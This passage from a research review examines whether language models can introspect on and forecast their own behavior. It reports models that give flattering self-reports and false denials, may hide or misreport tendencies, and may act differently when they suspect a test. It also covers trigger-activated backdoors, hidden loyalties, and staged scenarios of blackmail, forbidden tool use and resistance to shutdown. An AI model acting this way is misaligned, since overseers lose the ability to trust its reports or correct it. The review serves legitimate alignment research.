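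A constant push of this kind can explain a habit that shows up everywhere, but it explains less well how a model knows about a habit that appears only under certain conditions. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) reports that Wang and colleagues (2025) found self-awareness weakened when training confined a behavior to cases containing a trigger, such as a particular phrase. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) tested models with five kinds of hidden trigger. At first, none could name a trigger that worked. After supervised fine-tuning, they scored at most 0.008 out of 1 on naming the trigger, while reinforcement learning that rewarded working triggers raised the scores to between 0.54 and 1. During that training, the models proposed many triggers and learned which ones worked, so they may have found the answer partly by trial and error. The code-writing model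 often proposed phrases that nobody had planted but that still made it write vulnerable code.

Many of the dispositions that matter for self-forecasts are conditional in the same way. In Pan's example of a hidden loyalty, the trigger is a password, and a preference-changing tool could also act as one. Suppose an assistant manipulates users only when it has such a tool, which happens in one conversation in a thousand. If it describes its usual conduct, it will say that it doesn't manipulate people, which is accurate except in the conversations where it has the tool.

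### Noticing an injected thought

Other experiments test whether a model can report what is currently happening inside it. As a network processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded the activations of Claude models as they read a request to talk about a certain word. He then subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a pattern representing the word's meaning. He told the model that he might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations on some trials, and asked whether it detected anything.

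At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and correctly named the concept about 20 percent of the time. A trial counted only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words. It reported no injections in 100 trials without one. Injections also didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias toward "yes" doesn't explain the result.

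In one odd failure, the model denied detecting anything after an injection of "ocean", but added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey didn't mention injections and only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, its response suggested real detection in just 2 of 50 trials.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually said it was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations from before that point, the model tended to accept the word as its own. The model's judgment of what it intended therefore seems to depend on its earlier internal state, not only on the text. But altering that state can also lead a model to claim an intention it never had.

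Even a model that reported every injected thought accurately wouldn't necessarily know its own dispositions, because an injected thought is one event in one situation. Someone who notices that she is hungry doesn't learn whether she would steal food in a famine. An assistant might likewise report accurately that it isn't thinking about manipulation without knowing what it would think if it had the means to manipulate people.

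The two kinds of knowledge may still be connected. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) points out that models can sometimes describe a learned habit even when fine-tuning only added a fixed pattern to their activations, much like a permanent injection. If the same mechanism detects injections and learned habits, a model could notice a habit that is active while it is answering, but would probably miss one that has not been triggered.

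Singh and colleagues question what the models detect. In Lindsey's design, every injection also makes the model's internal state unusual, so a model that detects any irregularity would pass. They added trials in which they told the model, in the prompt, that it was obsessed with a concept, without directly editing its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had passed a version of Lindsey's test, often classified these trials as injections, and they couldn't separate the two even when "manipulation of the text" was an available answer. Singh and colleagues couldn't run this test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, and they don't conclude that models are unable to introspect. They concede that a system could observe its own states without knowing what caused them. A prompt about an obsession does change a model's activations, so a report of something unusual would be correct in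 both cases.

A model may also need very little self-knowledge to detect an injection. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed the activations for one of nine sentences and asked a model which one, so random guessing would be right about 11 percent of the time. The finished OLMo 3 32B model was right 89.6 percent of the time when the disturbance was at the first layer, but 37.7 percent when it was six layers later. They also trained a simple classifier to find the answer in the model's activations. Early in the model's training, the classifier was right 98.3 percent of the time, while the model itself was guessing at random. Even on an untrained network, the classifier was right 37.2 percent of the time. A disturbance this strong is easy to detect in the activations, so a model that can detect it may have no access to subtler things,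 such as its reasons for a decision.

### When an outsider predicts as well

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue that a report counts as introspection only if it comes from a process more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They compare a report that fails this test to one from a person who has just woken up and is shown a thermometer reading taken while they slept. The person can say whether they have a fever, but so could anyone else who saw the reading.

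In one experiment, four models each wrote a sentence and then judged whether their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word, was high or low. They nearly always said "high" when asked for a crazy sentence and "low" when asked for a factual one, whatever the real setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's from its sentence, and neither judgment beat chance. This is good evidence that a plausible self-report can come from general knowledge about language models. It is weaker evidence about dispositions, because temperature acts on the network's output after the network has computed it. A model could know its own tendencies well and still have no way to detect this setting.

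Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in experiments that seemed to show models reading their own activations. In one, experimenters had divided short descriptions of actions into two groups according to the activations they caused in a model, shown the model some labelled examples, and asked it to label new ones. The model did well, but a simple classifier that saw only the words, before the model had processed them in context, did at least as well. When Singh and colleagues used an arbitrary grouping unrelated to the descriptions' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the larger group, so it had apparently been sorting the descriptions by their meaning.

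The most direct challenge to Binder and colleagues' result applies their test to more natural behavior. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI investigator search for unexpected behavior in a model's responses and run experiments to explain it. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed what a piece of code did in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed two values in the code from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The researchers turned such findings into yes-or-no questions about whether a specific edit to the prompt would substantially change the model's behavior. These questions are about how behavior depends on circumstances, so they are much closer to a self-forecast than questions about the second character of an answer.

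Training on such questions improved Qwen3 8B substantially and brought it close to Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model that was given only the conversation. The skill also carried over to a different kind of question. In one test, users described a dispute and said who they thought was in the wrong, and the model was asked whether removing that opinion would have changed its verdict. Before training, Qwen3 8B answered "yes" every time. Afterwards, it answered "yes" in 82 percent of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9 percent of those where it hadn't.

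But the improvement didn't depend on the model predicting itself. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 23,944 questions about Qwen, and then did the same with questions about Llama. In both cases, the other model predicted as well as the model itself. They also trained models to explain their own behavior in their own words. These explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they were confident and specific but often wrong.

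Blandfort and Pawar found that fine-tuning a model to predict itself also changes the behavior it has to predict. A model trained this way might therefore lose its advantage, because it learns to predict how it behaved before the training. Karvonen and colleagues tried to prevent this with a penalty that kept Qwen's ordinary behavior almost unchanged, but its predictions did not improve.

Many of the positive and negative findings are compatible because they concern different facts. A model may be able to anticipate a one-word answer but not tell which features of a long prompt are driving its response. It may also describe a habit that affects everything it does but miss one that appears only after a trigger. The findings of Karvonen and colleagues and Li and colleagues (2026) are harder to reconcile. Both trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect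 their answers. Li and colleagues used only planted hints, such as a suggested answer to a test question, and found that models had an advantage in predicting themselves. Binder and colleagues had found no such advantage with hints in GPT-4o and Llama 70B.

Karvonen and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Privileged access may be fragile and appear only with some models and tasks. Or a model may need to learn how it generally behaves before it can use any inside information, and an outsider can learn that general behavior equally well. With planted hints there is little to learn, so an advantage could appear quickly, while varied natural behavior might require far more than 24,000 examples. If the second explanation is right, the self-trained model should begin to outperform the outsider as the training set grows. Binder and colleagues found a clear advantage on short answers after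 training on 30,000 examples, not many more than 24,000, perhaps because a model can simulate a one-word answer without first learning much about itself.

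## Experiments on whether models can forecast their behavior in described situations

Blandfort and Pawar asked models questions like how often they would give in to a user who wrongly insists that they have made a mistake, or break a company's rules to satisfy a customer. Answers to these questions are more useful to a developer than a forecast of the second character of a reply. The researchers measured what the models did and checked whether asking them was worthwhile by comparing their forecasts with the outside view, a prediction of a model's behavior made without asking that model.

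### How the test works

One of their tests concerns sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects, 20 questions per subject. When Llama answered correctly, the user insisted that a different option was right. Llama's sycophancy rate for a subject is the share of its correct answers that it then abandoned.

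They also asked Llama how many times in 100 such situations it would change its answer. It answered zero for every subject. When they showed it the exact questions and the user's objection, its predictions varied and had a correlation of 0.20 with the measured rates. The researchers then predicted each of Llama's rates by averaging the other models' rates, which gave a correlation of 0.37.

The correlation is 1 if predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the measured rates, and around 0 if they are unrelated. A predictor that always gives the same answer scores 0 because it doesn't identify which situations are riskier. The correlation doesn't measure whether predictions are too high or too low overall, so a model that predicted 1 percent when the measured rate was 40 percent and 2 percent when it was 80 percent would still score 1. Blandfort and Pawar therefore report the average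 error separately.

Even a perfect forecaster could not reach a correlation of 1, because the measured rates contain chance error. If Llama gets 16 questions right in a subject and abandons 8 of those answers, its measured rate is 50 percent, with a standard error of 12.5 percentage points. The researchers estimated the highest correlation that this error allows, which they call the noise ceiling, and dropped any combination of model and test where the ceiling was below about 0.71.

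The researchers used 34 subjects to select the wording and settings for each method and the other 23 for a single final test, to avoid choosing methods that worked only by chance. Of the 13 expectations they had written down beforehand, nine held exactly, one held partly and three failed.

The full study covers nine evaluations. Besides sycophancy, they measure:

- accuracy on the same academic questions
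- discrimination in decisions about loans, jobs and parole
- choosing an answer the model thinks is wrong because it earns more points
- using forbidden tools under pressure
- lying under pressure
- breaking an airline's policy for a persistent customer
- handing such a customer over to a human
- blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die in staged emergencies

The researchers compared fifteen prediction methods on twelve model entries. Six are small or medium-sized models. The other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without written reasoning.

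### What the answers predicted

The table gives average correlations on the final test for the most informative comparisons.

| Information available | Who makes the prediction, and about whom | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
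| The model's measured rates in other conditions | Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | Other models, about themselves, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured rates in the same conditions | Nobody; the researchers take the average | 0.53 |

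The first row is closest to an ordinary self-forecast. At 0.04, the answer is almost no help in telling which situations are riskier. Giving the model its own record raises the figure to 0.19, so past behavior helps, but Claude Sonnet 4 predicted better from the same record. Claude might just be a better analyst, so Blandfort and Pawar had each of the six smaller models read its own record and the records of the other five. The models predicted no better from their own record (0.24) than from another model's (0.25).

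When the models saw the exact questions, the correlation rose to 0.24, which still accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in a typical test. The models did as well, at 0.28, when asked about AI agents in general. The difference is too small to distinguish from chance, but the result suggests that asking a model about itself gives little if any advantage.

The 0.35 for other models' answers is partly an effect of averaging several predictions, which removes some of their random error. A group would therefore tend to beat one model even if each member knew equally little. A fairer comparison takes one model's answers at a time. Those answers correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behavior and at 0.25 with the behavior of other models. If models were describing themselves, the difference should have been much larger.

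Calculating the 0.53 in the last row requires results from other models tested in the same conditions, so a figure like it isn't available for situations that are impossible to test. Blandfort and Pawar use it to find out how much of a model's behavior is common to AI models, not as a standard that every self-forecast has to beat.

### How much there was to know

A model can't show special knowledge of itself if all models behave alike. Let r be the correlation between a model's rates and the average of the other models' rates, and let c be the noise ceiling. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the model-specific share of its behavior as

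1 − (r / c)².

With r = 0.6 and c = 0.9, for example, the share is about 56 percent. The share was about 4 percent for academic accuracy, because models do poorly in the same subjects. It was about 10 percent for choosing wrong answers to gain points and about 97 percent for breaking the airline's policy.

The airline test therefore gave the models the best opportunity to show self-knowledge. The average of other models was useless there (−0.09), and self-knowledge didn't make up for this, since direct self-reports (0.01) and predictions from the exact material (0.11) were hardly better. This is weak evidence, because the final test had only seven conditions and the models saw only the start of a long conversation.

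The researchers found one small positive result. After they accounted for the average behavior of other models, a model's predictions from the exact questions still had a correlation of 0.12 with its behavior, mostly because of the discrimination and sycophancy tests. Some of this correlation could come from skill at reading the questions rather than self-knowledge. Direct self-reports added nothing detectable.

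### Flattering answers

Models reliably predicted less bad behavior from themselves than from AI agents in general. On six evaluations where a high rate means harm, they put their own rate about 15 percentage points lower, or 9 points lower when they could see the exact questions. On academic accuracy, where a high rate is good, they rated themselves higher than AI agents in general. The students studied by Epley and Dunning similarly predicted better conduct from themselves than from their peers.

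Models can predict better behavior from themselves than from AI agents in general and still be accurate. When they predicted how often they would choose a wrong answer to earn points, they were only 2 percentage points too low on average, while their predictions about AI agents in general were 31 too high. But across all nine evaluations, direct self-reports were 19 percentage points too low, compared with 7 for the general question. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the final results, so they present it as descriptive.

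The forbidden-tools test shows why a denial can be worthless as evidence even if it is sometimes true. Every model said it would never use such a tool. Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning and GPT-5.5 in both settings never did, so their denials were accurate. Among the entries with some misuse to predict, the average rate was about 42 percent. If M means that a model will misuse the tools and D that it denies this, then P(D | M) and P(D | not M) are both 1, and Bayes' rule gives

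P(M | D) = P(M).

Hearing the denial should leave a listener exactly as worried as before.

Part of the problem may be how the question is worded. When asked what "you" would do, a model may state a policy, such as "I would not", and turn it into 0 percent. When asked about AI agents in general, it is more likely to estimate a frequency. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, 72 percent of individual self-reports were exactly zero, compared with 49 percent of reports about AI agents in general. Describing the behavior more explicitly made the denials stronger. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction of how often it would choose the high-scoring option fell from 75 percent to zero when the prompt described the behavior as picking a wrong answer for points.

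The models may have known the truth and hidden it, so Blandfort and Pawar tried a technique that survey researchers use for embarrassing topics. They gave a model a list of behaviors and asked only how many it would engage in, so that it never had to admit to a particular one. Comparing answers for lists with and without the sensitive item should reveal the hidden rate, but it revealed nothing useful. Informal language stopped one model's denials about forbidden tools and produced predictions with a correlation of about 0.47, but it didn't work for the other models.

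The academic test is also evidence that concealment isn't the full explanation. A model has no obvious reason to hide which subjects it finds hard, yet direct self-reports correlated with accuracy at only 0.06. When the six smaller models made predictions about one another, with each model identified by name, all five others predicted Llama 3.3's strong and weak subjects better than Llama did. Blandfort and Pawar concede that they can't fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting, so some of the false denials may have been insincere.

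### Larger models

Blandfort and Pawar found no clear evidence that more capable models report on themselves more accurately, so developers can't assume that self-knowledge will come with general ability. On the four evaluations that allow a comparison, the correlation between direct self-reports and behavior was only 0.02 higher for the frontier models than for the smaller ones. The 95 percent interval runs from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is possible, and Blandfort and Pawar say the result doesn't show that the two groups are equal. Across all twelve entries, more capable models tended to give better self-reports (a correlation of 0.48), but with so few entries this could easily be chance.

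Where frontier models did improve with reasoning, they also got better at predicting AI agents in general. This suggests that reasoning helped them work out what behavior a test would elicit, which could make their forecasts more accurate without any new self-knowledge. The study used only low-effort reasoning, so it didn't test what a model could work out about itself with much more time.

### Training a model on its own record

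Developers could try to teach a model how it behaves. Blandfort and Pawar did this with four models, using yes-or-no questions about 151 kinds of behavior. Depending on the question, answering "yes" either affirmed or rejected the behavior. They measured how much more often a model affirmed a behavior when that meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". This tendency differs a lot between models, so general knowledge of AI is little help in predicting it. The researchers then fine-tuned each model to predict how often it would answer "yes" to a given kind of question.

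The difficulty is that fine-tuning changes behavior as well as predictions. Let M₀ be the original model, B(M) the behavior of a model M, and T(b) the model that results from training M₀ on a record b. One round of training produces

M₁ = T(B(M₀)).

M₁ has learned to describe B(M₀), but its own behavior is now B(M₁). To be sure the record still describes the model, the developer needs a fixed point, meaning a model whose behavior stays the same when it is trained on a record of that behavior. This is like the self-consistent forecasts discussed earlier, except that the change comes from training rather than announcing the forecast. A developer could measure M₁ and train again on the new record, but repeating this is not guaranteed to converge.

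| Model | Before training: fit with its own behavior | After training: fit with its new behavior | After training: fit with its old behavior | Average change in behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 27 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 5 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 12 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 4 points |

All four models improved. Qwen shows the problem most clearly, since its predictions fit its old behavior better than its new behavior. Blandfort and Pawar describe Llama in the same way, but their figures show that its predictions fit its new behavior better, even though its behavior had changed the most. So training on an old record can still produce good predictions of new behavior, but a developer has to measure the new behavior to know whether it has.

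The gains were also narrow. After this training, all four models gave better self-reports about discrimination, even after the researchers subtracted the effect of the models' behavior becoming more typical, but they did not improve consistently on sycophancy or academic accuracy. Training of the kind Binder and colleagues used raised Llama's accuracy in predicting properties of single replies from 46 to 74 percent, but its average correlation for direct self-reports rose only from 0.18 to 0.19.

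Blandfort and Pawar offer a hypothesis for why the benefit of training doesn't spread to other behavior. Training can teach a model to report a single reply that it simulates internally, but a rate across hundreds of situations may not be present in its activations at any one moment. The model has the tendency, but it may have no stored number for how often it acts that way. Training could then add that number as a memorized fact, which wouldn't help the model forecast other behavior.

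### Stated preferences and actual choices

Other researchers ask models what they prefer instead of how often they would do something. Some experiments find a very small stated-revealed gap, which is the difference between what a model says it prefers or would do and what it does when tested.

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues asked five frontier models to choose between pairs of donation recipients from a set of 72. In separate conversations, a user asked the models which of two recipients to donate to. The models' preferences and their advice ranked the recipients almost identically, with correlations from 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they liked less, although nobody had told them to act on their preferences.

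The link largely disappeared when the models had to perform tasks. Slama and colleagues told them that correct answers to reading questions would win money for a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one tended to do worse, and two showed no clear pattern. In one of the models with a significant effect, accuracy rose only from 88.9 percent for the least preferred recipients to 89.5 percent for the most preferred. The researchers detected no effect on longer tasks involving web research or computer security, but they warn that they ran too few trials to detect a small one.

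A model may know its own preferences even if they have only a weak effect on its work, just as a person can prefer one charity and still work equally hard for another. A model that said it preferred charity A but would give everyone the same quality of help would have been roughly right. The preference is a poor basis for predicting the model's work, but the researchers didn't ask the models to make that prediction.

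Other experiments test whether preferences can motivate a model. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a single ranking of outcomes to each of seven models' choices, and the rankings correctly predicted 94 percent of further choices of the same kind. As its title indicates, the preferences did not act as incentives. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* similarly uses a competition to test whether preferred outcomes affect a model's performance. Consistent choices on paper therefore may not show how hard a model would try to bring about the outcomes it prefers.

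Models seem to have preferences that affect what they choose to work on. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models avoided tedious tasks and questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, even if it would have helped. The experiment didn't compare these choices with the models' stated preferences, but a useful self-forecast would have to mention these tendencies.

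### How the wording changes the gap

The size of the gap also depends on which answers a model may give. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to choose between 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract. They then presented 3,000 dilemmas in which the values conflicted and compared the two resulting rankings. The models had to pick a side in one version, while in another they could also answer that it depended or that they had no preference.

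| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Agreement between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May decline to choose | Must choose | Higher; about 0.7 for the same model |
| May decline to choose | May decline to choose | Near zero or negative for many models |

Suppose a model strongly prefers truthfulness to creativity but has no settled view on privacy and justice. If it has to choose between those two, its answer may be arbitrary, and it may well choose differently in a dilemma. Letting it decline removes this comparison, so the remaining stated preferences fit its choices better. The fit improves because the researchers no longer treat an arbitrary answer as a preference, even though the model doesn't know itself any better. When the model can decline in the dilemmas too, so few choices remain that the ranking of revealed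 preferences becomes unreliable. The low figure in the last row is therefore poor evidence that the model acts against its values.

"It depends" is often the honest answer when a model forecasts its own behavior. On the abstract questions, the models gave a neutral answer at least 48 percent of the time, and some always did. If a developer forces a model to choose, it will give a definite forecast even though it may have no definite disposition.

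Mahajan and colleagues also tried to make models follow their stated values by putting each model's own ranking of them in its instructions. This often reduced the models' agreement with their rankings, and consistently did so for Claude models. The researchers relate this to earlier work by Liu and colleagues, who found that such instructions helped much more with three values than with six. A sincere statement of priorities may be too crude to settle cases where many values conflict, even when it is in the model's instructions.

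### Reasoning before acting

Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, tested whether a model follows its values more closely if it thinks first, using 4,941 situations in which someone seeks advice. For each one, a model first rated whether its advice should encourage or discourage each of ten values, such as security, achievement and tradition. It then gave the advice, either immediately or after four steps of written reasoning. Another model judged which values the advice supported.

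The measure of agreement, called macro-F1, is 1 when the stated and expressed values match perfectly. Random labels would score about 0.3. The figures come from the 500 situations that all four models faced.

| Model | Immediate advice | Advice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.44 | 0.40 |

Reasoning made three models less consistent with their stated values and one slightly more consistent. GPT-4o's final advice often left out values that had appeared in its reasoning, especially achievement, power and stimulation. Rakshit and colleagues conclude that a model can appear to reason from its principles without acting on them.

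The low overall scores probably exaggerate the problem. The scoring treats a value that the advice never mentions as neutral, so a model that endorses security but gives a short answer about something else counts as inconsistent. The judging model also agreed only moderately well with human annotators. These flaws less clearly explain the drop after reasoning, because they affect both kinds of advice, though perhaps not equally. The model may also have thought of a good reason to give different advice. In that case, its first statement was still a poor forecast, but the model did not fail to act on its values.

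### Why the findings differ

The correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 in the donation study and the 0.04 in *Strangers to Themselves* measure very different things. A model that names its preferred charity and then recommends a charity is making nearly the same judgment twice. A model that predicts whether it will abandon correct answers more often in one subject than in another has to estimate how pressure affects many separate replies. Agreement is high when the question closely resembles the behavior and low when the model has to predict something it doesn't normally put into words.

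The donation study also doesn't compare how well a model's own preferences and other models' preferences predict its advice. If other models rank the recipients in much the same way, their preferences might predict the advice almost as well. Blandfort and Pawar raise this objection to studies on both sides of the debate.

The prompts in some experiments may create a gap. Nottingham, in *lit review stated vs revealed preferences*, criticizes a 2025 study by Gu and colleagues for telling the model that it was a man named Peter with an attractive appearance and a certain salary. The model's choices as Peter may show how it thinks Peter would behave. Nottingham, who co-wrote *Mind the Gap*, finds other prompts in the study reasonable.

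Mistakes in carrying out a preference can also look like a different preference. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that estimating preferences together with flaws in decision-making predicted new choices better than estimating preferences alone. An assistant might truthfully say that it wants to protect a user's savings, predict that it will, and then lose them through bad arithmetic. Its account of its values might still be right even though its forecast was wrong.

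### Why harder cases may be different

All nine evaluations in *Strangers to Themselves* are public, so models may have read about them in training. This should have made prediction easier, which strengthens the negative result. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, is a more serious problem because it can change the behavior researchers measure. Suppose an assistant would break a rule in 30 percent of real cases but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects one during the experiment, researchers would score an honest prediction of 30 percent as wrong and a prediction of zero as right.

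Blandfort and Pawar couldn't detect this. Some frontier models never misbehaved in the forbidden-tools test or the staged emergencies, and the researchers excluded these results because they contained no variation to predict. These models may have been safe, or they may have recognized the scenarios as tests. The forum post *stated values revealed habits* argues that most current tests of this kind would fail to predict behavior in real use even if models didn't explicitly notice they were being tested.

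The staged emergencies come closest to the situations that worry safety researchers. In some versions where a model could let a person die, misconduct rates reached 85 percent. Even when shown the whole scenario, including the emails, models predicted that they would almost never misbehave. The average of other models was also less useful here than in most other tests (0.30). The most accurate method was to generate new scenarios from a short description and observe what the model did in them (0.56), although it did poorly in most other tests.

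These are still simulations with nothing at stake, and most of the other evaluations are much milder. Nobody gave a model a real chance to escape human control or a working tool for changing what people want. Such extreme cases might be easier to forecast in one respect. A model may know that it would refuse to help with a massacre without knowing whether it gives in to users on chemistry questions 12 or 18 percent of the time. Correlation across conditions can't measure that kind of knowledge, because the behavior of a model that always refuses doesn't vary.

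In other respects, the tests were easier than the forecasts developers need. Apart from the fine-tuned models, each model had to predict its own behavior with the same weights and no long period of reflection between the prediction and the behavior.

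## Experiments on how reasoning and self-editing change a model's values

*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure whether language models were becoming more likely to abandon their goals on reflection. The results are now mostly of historical interest, because they come from models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation, which are far behind current ones. But the paper's account of how ordinary competence could lead a model to drop its goals doesn't depend on those models.

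### Stepping back from a task

A property of an AI is reflectively stable if the AI would keep it when given the chance to modify itself. Common training methods don't aim for reflective stability, and early models behaved well enough without it. Lucassen and colleagues wanted to know whether models capable of taking over long research projects would also behave well enough without it.

They picture an agent's goals as a stack, with the most general at the top and each of the others serving the one above it. For example, an assistant might be comparing two savings accounts in order to find a better interest rate, because a user asked for help with money, because it helps users. On long tasks, an agent has to notice when part of its plan isn't working and go back to a higher goal to make a new one. Lucassen and colleagues call this stepping back, and propose a rule for when to do it, the counterfactual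 priority change criterion. Let g₁, …, gₙ be the stack from top to bottom, and let P(I; g₁, …, gᵢ) be the immediate priority the agent would arrive at if it kept only the top i goals and planned again using its current information I. The agent should step back when

P(I; g₁, …, gᵢ) ≠ gₙ for some i.

An agent wastes time if it steps back too early and has to rebuild the same plan, or too late, after more work on a plan it is going to abandon. Checking the whole stack before every action would be slow, so Lucassen and colleagues expect real agents only to approximate the rule, though more closely as they become more capable.

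The rule is risky because it also applies to the assistant's highest-level goals. If thinking about why it helps users would lead the assistant to stop helping them, the rule tells it to think about that. For this to happen, the agent must step back roughly when the rule says it should, and its preferences must be unstable, meaning that it would change its high-level preferences if it examined them. An agent with unstable values can behave well indefinitely if it never examines them. The reasoning of Herd's SuperClaude reaches its top-level goals in much the same way. A sincere forecast could also fail because the agent has not yet considered the question that would change its mind.

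### What the early tests found

To test stepping back, Lucassen and colleagues gave models quadratic equations that factoring couldn't solve, and told them to try factoring first and switch to the quadratic formula only if necessary. They then cut off each written solution at regular intervals and asked the model whether it should change its approach at that point. GPT-4 became more likely to say "yes" shortly before the place where it had switched, both when it could reason before answering and when it had to answer in a single word. GPT-3.5 showed no such pattern.

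GPT-4's judgment about whether to change course was therefore somewhat predictive of when it would. But the forecast covered only a few lines of algebra. The result also depends on how the researchers worded the question, since several reasonable wordings gave noticeably different answers and they had no good way to choose among them.

In a second, related experiment, the models repeatedly chose among three options with different average payoffs and had to work out which was best. GPT-3.5 did worst. None of the three GPT-4 versions consistently beat the others or reliably settled on the best option.

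To study preference instability, the researchers used the card game *Dominion*. They asked models which card they preferred in every pair from a set of six, and looked for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A player with cyclic preferences could pay a little for each of three trades and end up with the card they started with. When the researchers pointed out a cycle and asked whether the model wanted to remove it, GPT-4 always did, but GPT-3.5 did not.

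Lucassen and colleagues report in their abstract that both risk factors increased with capability, but the card results are more ambiguous. GPT-4 was more likely to revise inconsistent preferences, but it had far fewer of them to begin with. The researchers say it isn't clear how to interpret the lower count. More capable models might be approaching a stable set of preferences that includes accepting human correction, or one that excludes it, with the change becoming visible only when few inconsistencies remain.

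A cycle among cards is also easy to give up, because the player wants to win and the cycle is a mistake about how to do so. Removing it is closer to the routine revision of subgoals that Bostrom expects of any intelligent agent than to a change in what the agent ultimately wants. The result shows that a model can report a preference and then reject it as soon as someone points out what it implies, but it is not evidence that GPT-4 would have dropped honesty on reflection.

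### How a little reasoning changes the answers

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) compares a newer model's immediate answers with its answers after reasoning. Kaplan fine-tuned the open model Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. Because narrow training can cause broad misalignment, he then asked the fine-tuned models about non-medical topics.

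One set of 180 questions gave the model opportunities to gain resources, access or autonomy that its task didn't require, and an answer counted as aligned only if the model declined. Another set asked whether it would accept being stopped or modified. When an action was impossible in a chat, the question asked what the model would do, so some answers were self-forecasts. A different model classified the replies. Kaplan measured drift as the difference in the rate of aligned answers between a model trained on some harmful advice and one trained only on correct advice.

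The model trained on 75 percent harmful advice was indistinguishable from the reference model on the self-interest questions when it reasoned normally, but it gave aligned answers 30 percentage points less often with reasoning switched off. In a separate experiment, Kaplan limited the reasoning to a fixed number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. The table restates his results as the share of self-interest answers that were not aligned.

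| Reasoning allowed | Trained on correct advice | Trained on 75% harmful advice | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 36.5% | 20.9 points | 2.3 |
| 256 tokens | 6.1% | 10.8% | 4.7 points | 1.8 |
| 1,024 tokens | 5.3% | 7.0% | 1.7 points | 1.3 |
| 4,096 tokens | 3.3% | 7.7% | 4.4 points | 2.3 |

A few sentences of reasoning, often unfinished, removed almost four-fifths of the difference. But reasoning also improved the reference model, so any difference between the two models had less room to show. In relative terms, the harmfully trained model was as much worse than the reference model after 4,096 tokens of reasoning as with none. These ratios are based on few answers and vary a lot, so they don't show that reasoning had no effect on the drift. Kaplan argues that the reduced room explains only part of the change, because it could not hide a difference as large as 30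 points. Reasoning helped less for the model trained entirely on harmful advice. Its drift fell from about 40 points with no reasoning to 20 after 256 tokens, and only to about 17 with longer reasoning.

The model doesn't seem to have planned something bad and then written a harmless answer. When Kaplan had the reasoning classified, fewer than 2 percent of replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer. The content of the reasoning mattered, but it may not explain the whole reduction in drift. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots or a repeated sentence reduced the drift from 23 points to about 15, while 256 tokens of the model's own reasoning reduced it to 5. The effect of the filler is uncertain, because only one of four comparisons clearly distinguished it from no reasoning.

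Kaplan offers two further explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason first. Or reasoning may restore the influence of the model's original safety training. He suggests testing the first explanation by fine-tuning on the same answers with reasoning included. If the drift then appeared even after the model reasoned, the protection would have come from the lack of reasoning in the original training examples.

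### A forecast for one setting

Kaplan also tested the models' behavior directly by asking them new medical questions. The model trained on 75 percent harmful advice gave harmful answers to 42 percent of the questions with reasoning off and 2 percent with reasoning on.

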